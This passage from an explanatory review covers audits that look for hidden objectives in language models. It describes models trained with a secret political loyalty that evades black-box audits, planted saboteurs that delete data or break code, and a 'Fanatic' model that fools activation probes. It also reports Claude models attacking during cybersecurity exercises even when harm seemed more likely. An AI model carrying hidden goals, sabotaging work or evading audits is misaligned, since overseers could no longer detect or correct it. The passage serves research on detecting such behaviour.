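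Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, report much lower detection rates. They trained models of three sizes to favour a particular politician, but only in conversations with a certain kind of user. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of those conversations. Auditors who didn't know which politician the models favoured used five standard techniques and found the loyalty in none of 3,150 responses, including those from models trained on more diluted data. For a third of these responses, the auditors knew what kind of situation triggered the behaviour. When auditors knew the politician, the techniques succeeded between 0% and 17% of the time, depending on the model.

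The auditors raised false alarms when they knew both the politician and the situation. An automated auditor drew loyal-looking behaviour from the smallest trained model in 40% of its audits and from the untrained version of the same model in 70%. Reading the training data worked better than conversation, as it had in the March 2025 game. A language model that rated samples of the data found examples of the planted behaviour even when these were rare, though with less precision.

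### A blind test with clean models

Before releasing a model, Anthropic runs an automated audit, and a researcher reviews the results. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of this procedure on five models. They had trained three of them to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and left the other two benign. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher who had reviewed results in real audits then had two hours to classify the models.

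The researcher got all five right, putting the probability of sabotage above 97% for the three saboteurs and below 50% for the other two. The agent's summaries and average scores pointed to only one saboteur. The agent had noticed sabotage by the other two in individual conversations, but these were lost among thousands of others, many of which showed more general misbehaviour. The researcher found them by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

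Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide, and some of them wrote out their goal in their reasoning. There were also only three saboteurs, and an audit that caught only half of all such saboteurs would still catch all three one time in eight.

### Probing a liar and a fanatic

A probe could in principle catch a model that never states its objective, because it reads activations instead of words. Haralambiev's experiment with the Liar and the Fanatic tests how well this works when a model's harmful answers follow from reasons it writes out itself. The two models behaved much alike, with the Liar giving its hostile reply to 97.4% of questions about weight and the Fanatic to 94.9%.

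The first probe read the activations at the end of the question, before the model wrote anything. Haralambiev calibrated it on yes-or-no answers to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" The table shows how often the probe flagged each version of Mistral 7B, a model with 32 layers.

| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
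| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

In the middle layers, the probe flagged the Fanatic less often than the original model, which was never hostile. This supports the claim that the probe can't tell the Fanatic from an honest model. But the probe flags an honest model between 33% and 83% of the time, so it would be a poor detector even if no fanatics existed.

A second probe read the activations just before the final answer, after the Fanatic had written its justification. It flagged the Liar every time but never flagged the Fanatic. In a control experiment, Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's own text with a handwritten justification that had the same meaning, and the probe flagged the Fanatic every time. The result therefore depends on the exact wording, which makes Haralambiev's explanation, that the Fanatic believes its justification, less certain.

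The Fanatic's score was also abnormally high, at 10.05 on a scale where deceptive examples average 0 and honest ones average 1. An alarm for such extreme scores might catch it, if honest models don't score that high too. Anyone who read its replies would also catch it, because it writes out its reasons before insulting the user. The experiment, on models with 4 to 7 billion parameters, shows that one kind of probe can fail, but not that a full audit would.

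### Inferring objectives from training

A developer can also study how a model changed during training. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) presents Obj-Disco, a method that looks for a few objectives, described in ordinary language, whose combined scores approximate the reward used in training. The method needs access to that reward and to saved versions of the model from throughout training.

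1. Find the prompts on which the objectives found so far predict the reward worst.
2. Show a language model how the answers to these prompts changed during training, and ask it to describe the trend.
3. From the descriptions, choose the one that most improves the prediction.
4. Keep it if other language models can apply it consistently and the trend follows a regular curve. Then repeat.

Chen and colleagues tested Obj-Disco on a reward model designed to promote helpfulness. In 34 trials, it found a misaligned objective 58.8% of the time, typically a growing willingness to discuss illegal or unethical acts. A simpler method that showed a language model a random sample of answers never found one. Checking a fixed list of 15 objectives found one 44.1% of the time, but someone had to think of those 15 first. Nobody had planted the objective, so this test is closer to a real audit than most of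 the other experiments. But there was no known right answer, and a language model decided which objectives counted as misaligned.

In other tests, models trained on the discovered objectives earned more than 90% of the true reward that the original models earned. The method could still miss a hidden objective. It deliberately looks for trends that explain large errors on average and ignores isolated outliers, so it could easily overlook behaviour that appears on one prompt in a million. It also recovers what training rewarded, which may differ from what the model learned to pursue. And an outside auditor would rarely have the saved versions that the method needs.

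### Audits of released models

Developers now publish audit results when they release a model. In a July 2026 report, Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as its most aligned model so far on its automated behavioural audit. For a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, it reported a slight regression in overall misaligned behaviour. Such scores can rank models, but Treutlein and colleagues note that their absolute size means little because it depends on which prompts the auditors chose. Anthropic gave a similar warning in July 2026 about frequency estimates from searches designed to find failures. A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

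Misbehaviour that nobody planted can also appear outside an audit. During cybersecurity exercises, Claude models took actions that Anthropic judged misaligned, though narrow in scope. The models kept to their assigned exercises, and in some cases they tried to stop. When Anthropic edited one transcript to add stronger signs that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, while acknowledging that real harm had become more likely. The models never tried to conceal evidence of their actions, so these incidents are a poor guide to how well an audit would find a hidden objective.

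### What a failed search shows

Antivirus tests have a similar limitation. The 20 products described earlier stopped 99.79% of malware samples on average, but somebody had already caught all of those samples. Similarly, most audit experiments use models that somebody made for the experiment. Neither kind of test measures how often malware or hidden objectives that nobody has found would be missed.

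Malware that gets past a scanner often does visible damage, so someone eventually catches it and antivirus companies can include it in their next test. Auditors have no comparable supply of hidden objectives that arose on their own, so they can't check whether the ones researchers plant are typical. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that planted objectives are easier to find, because brief training on a single behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of a network.

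How reassuring a failed search should be depends on how often the search succeeds when there is something to find. Suppose that a model has a hidden objective with probability p, that the search finds it with probability d if it exists, and that the search never raises a false alarm. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model has a hidden objective after the search finds nothing is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

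If p is 10%, a figure chosen only for illustration, and d is 99%, a failed search lowers the probability to about 0.1%. If d is 58%, the rate for the best tool in AuditBench, the probability falls only to 4.5%. If d is 22%, the average across tools on AuditBench's hardest models, it falls only to 8%. If the search can't find this kind of objective at all, as with the auditors who didn't know the politician, the probability stays at 10%. An auditor who doesn't know d can't tell which of these results applies. False alarms would make a failed search slightly less reassuring, because fewer clean models would pass.

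Repeating the same search may not help much, because some objectives are much harder to find than others. In AuditBench, the agent with chat alone identified a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but scepticism of AI regulation in only 1 in 16. If each attempt had an independent 58% chance of success, five attempts would miss only about 1% of hidden objectives. At the other extreme, a method that always found half of all objectives and never found the other half would have a 50% detection rate, but repeating it after a failure would add nothing. As with malware detectors, a second search that works differently, such as a search of the training data, would add more.
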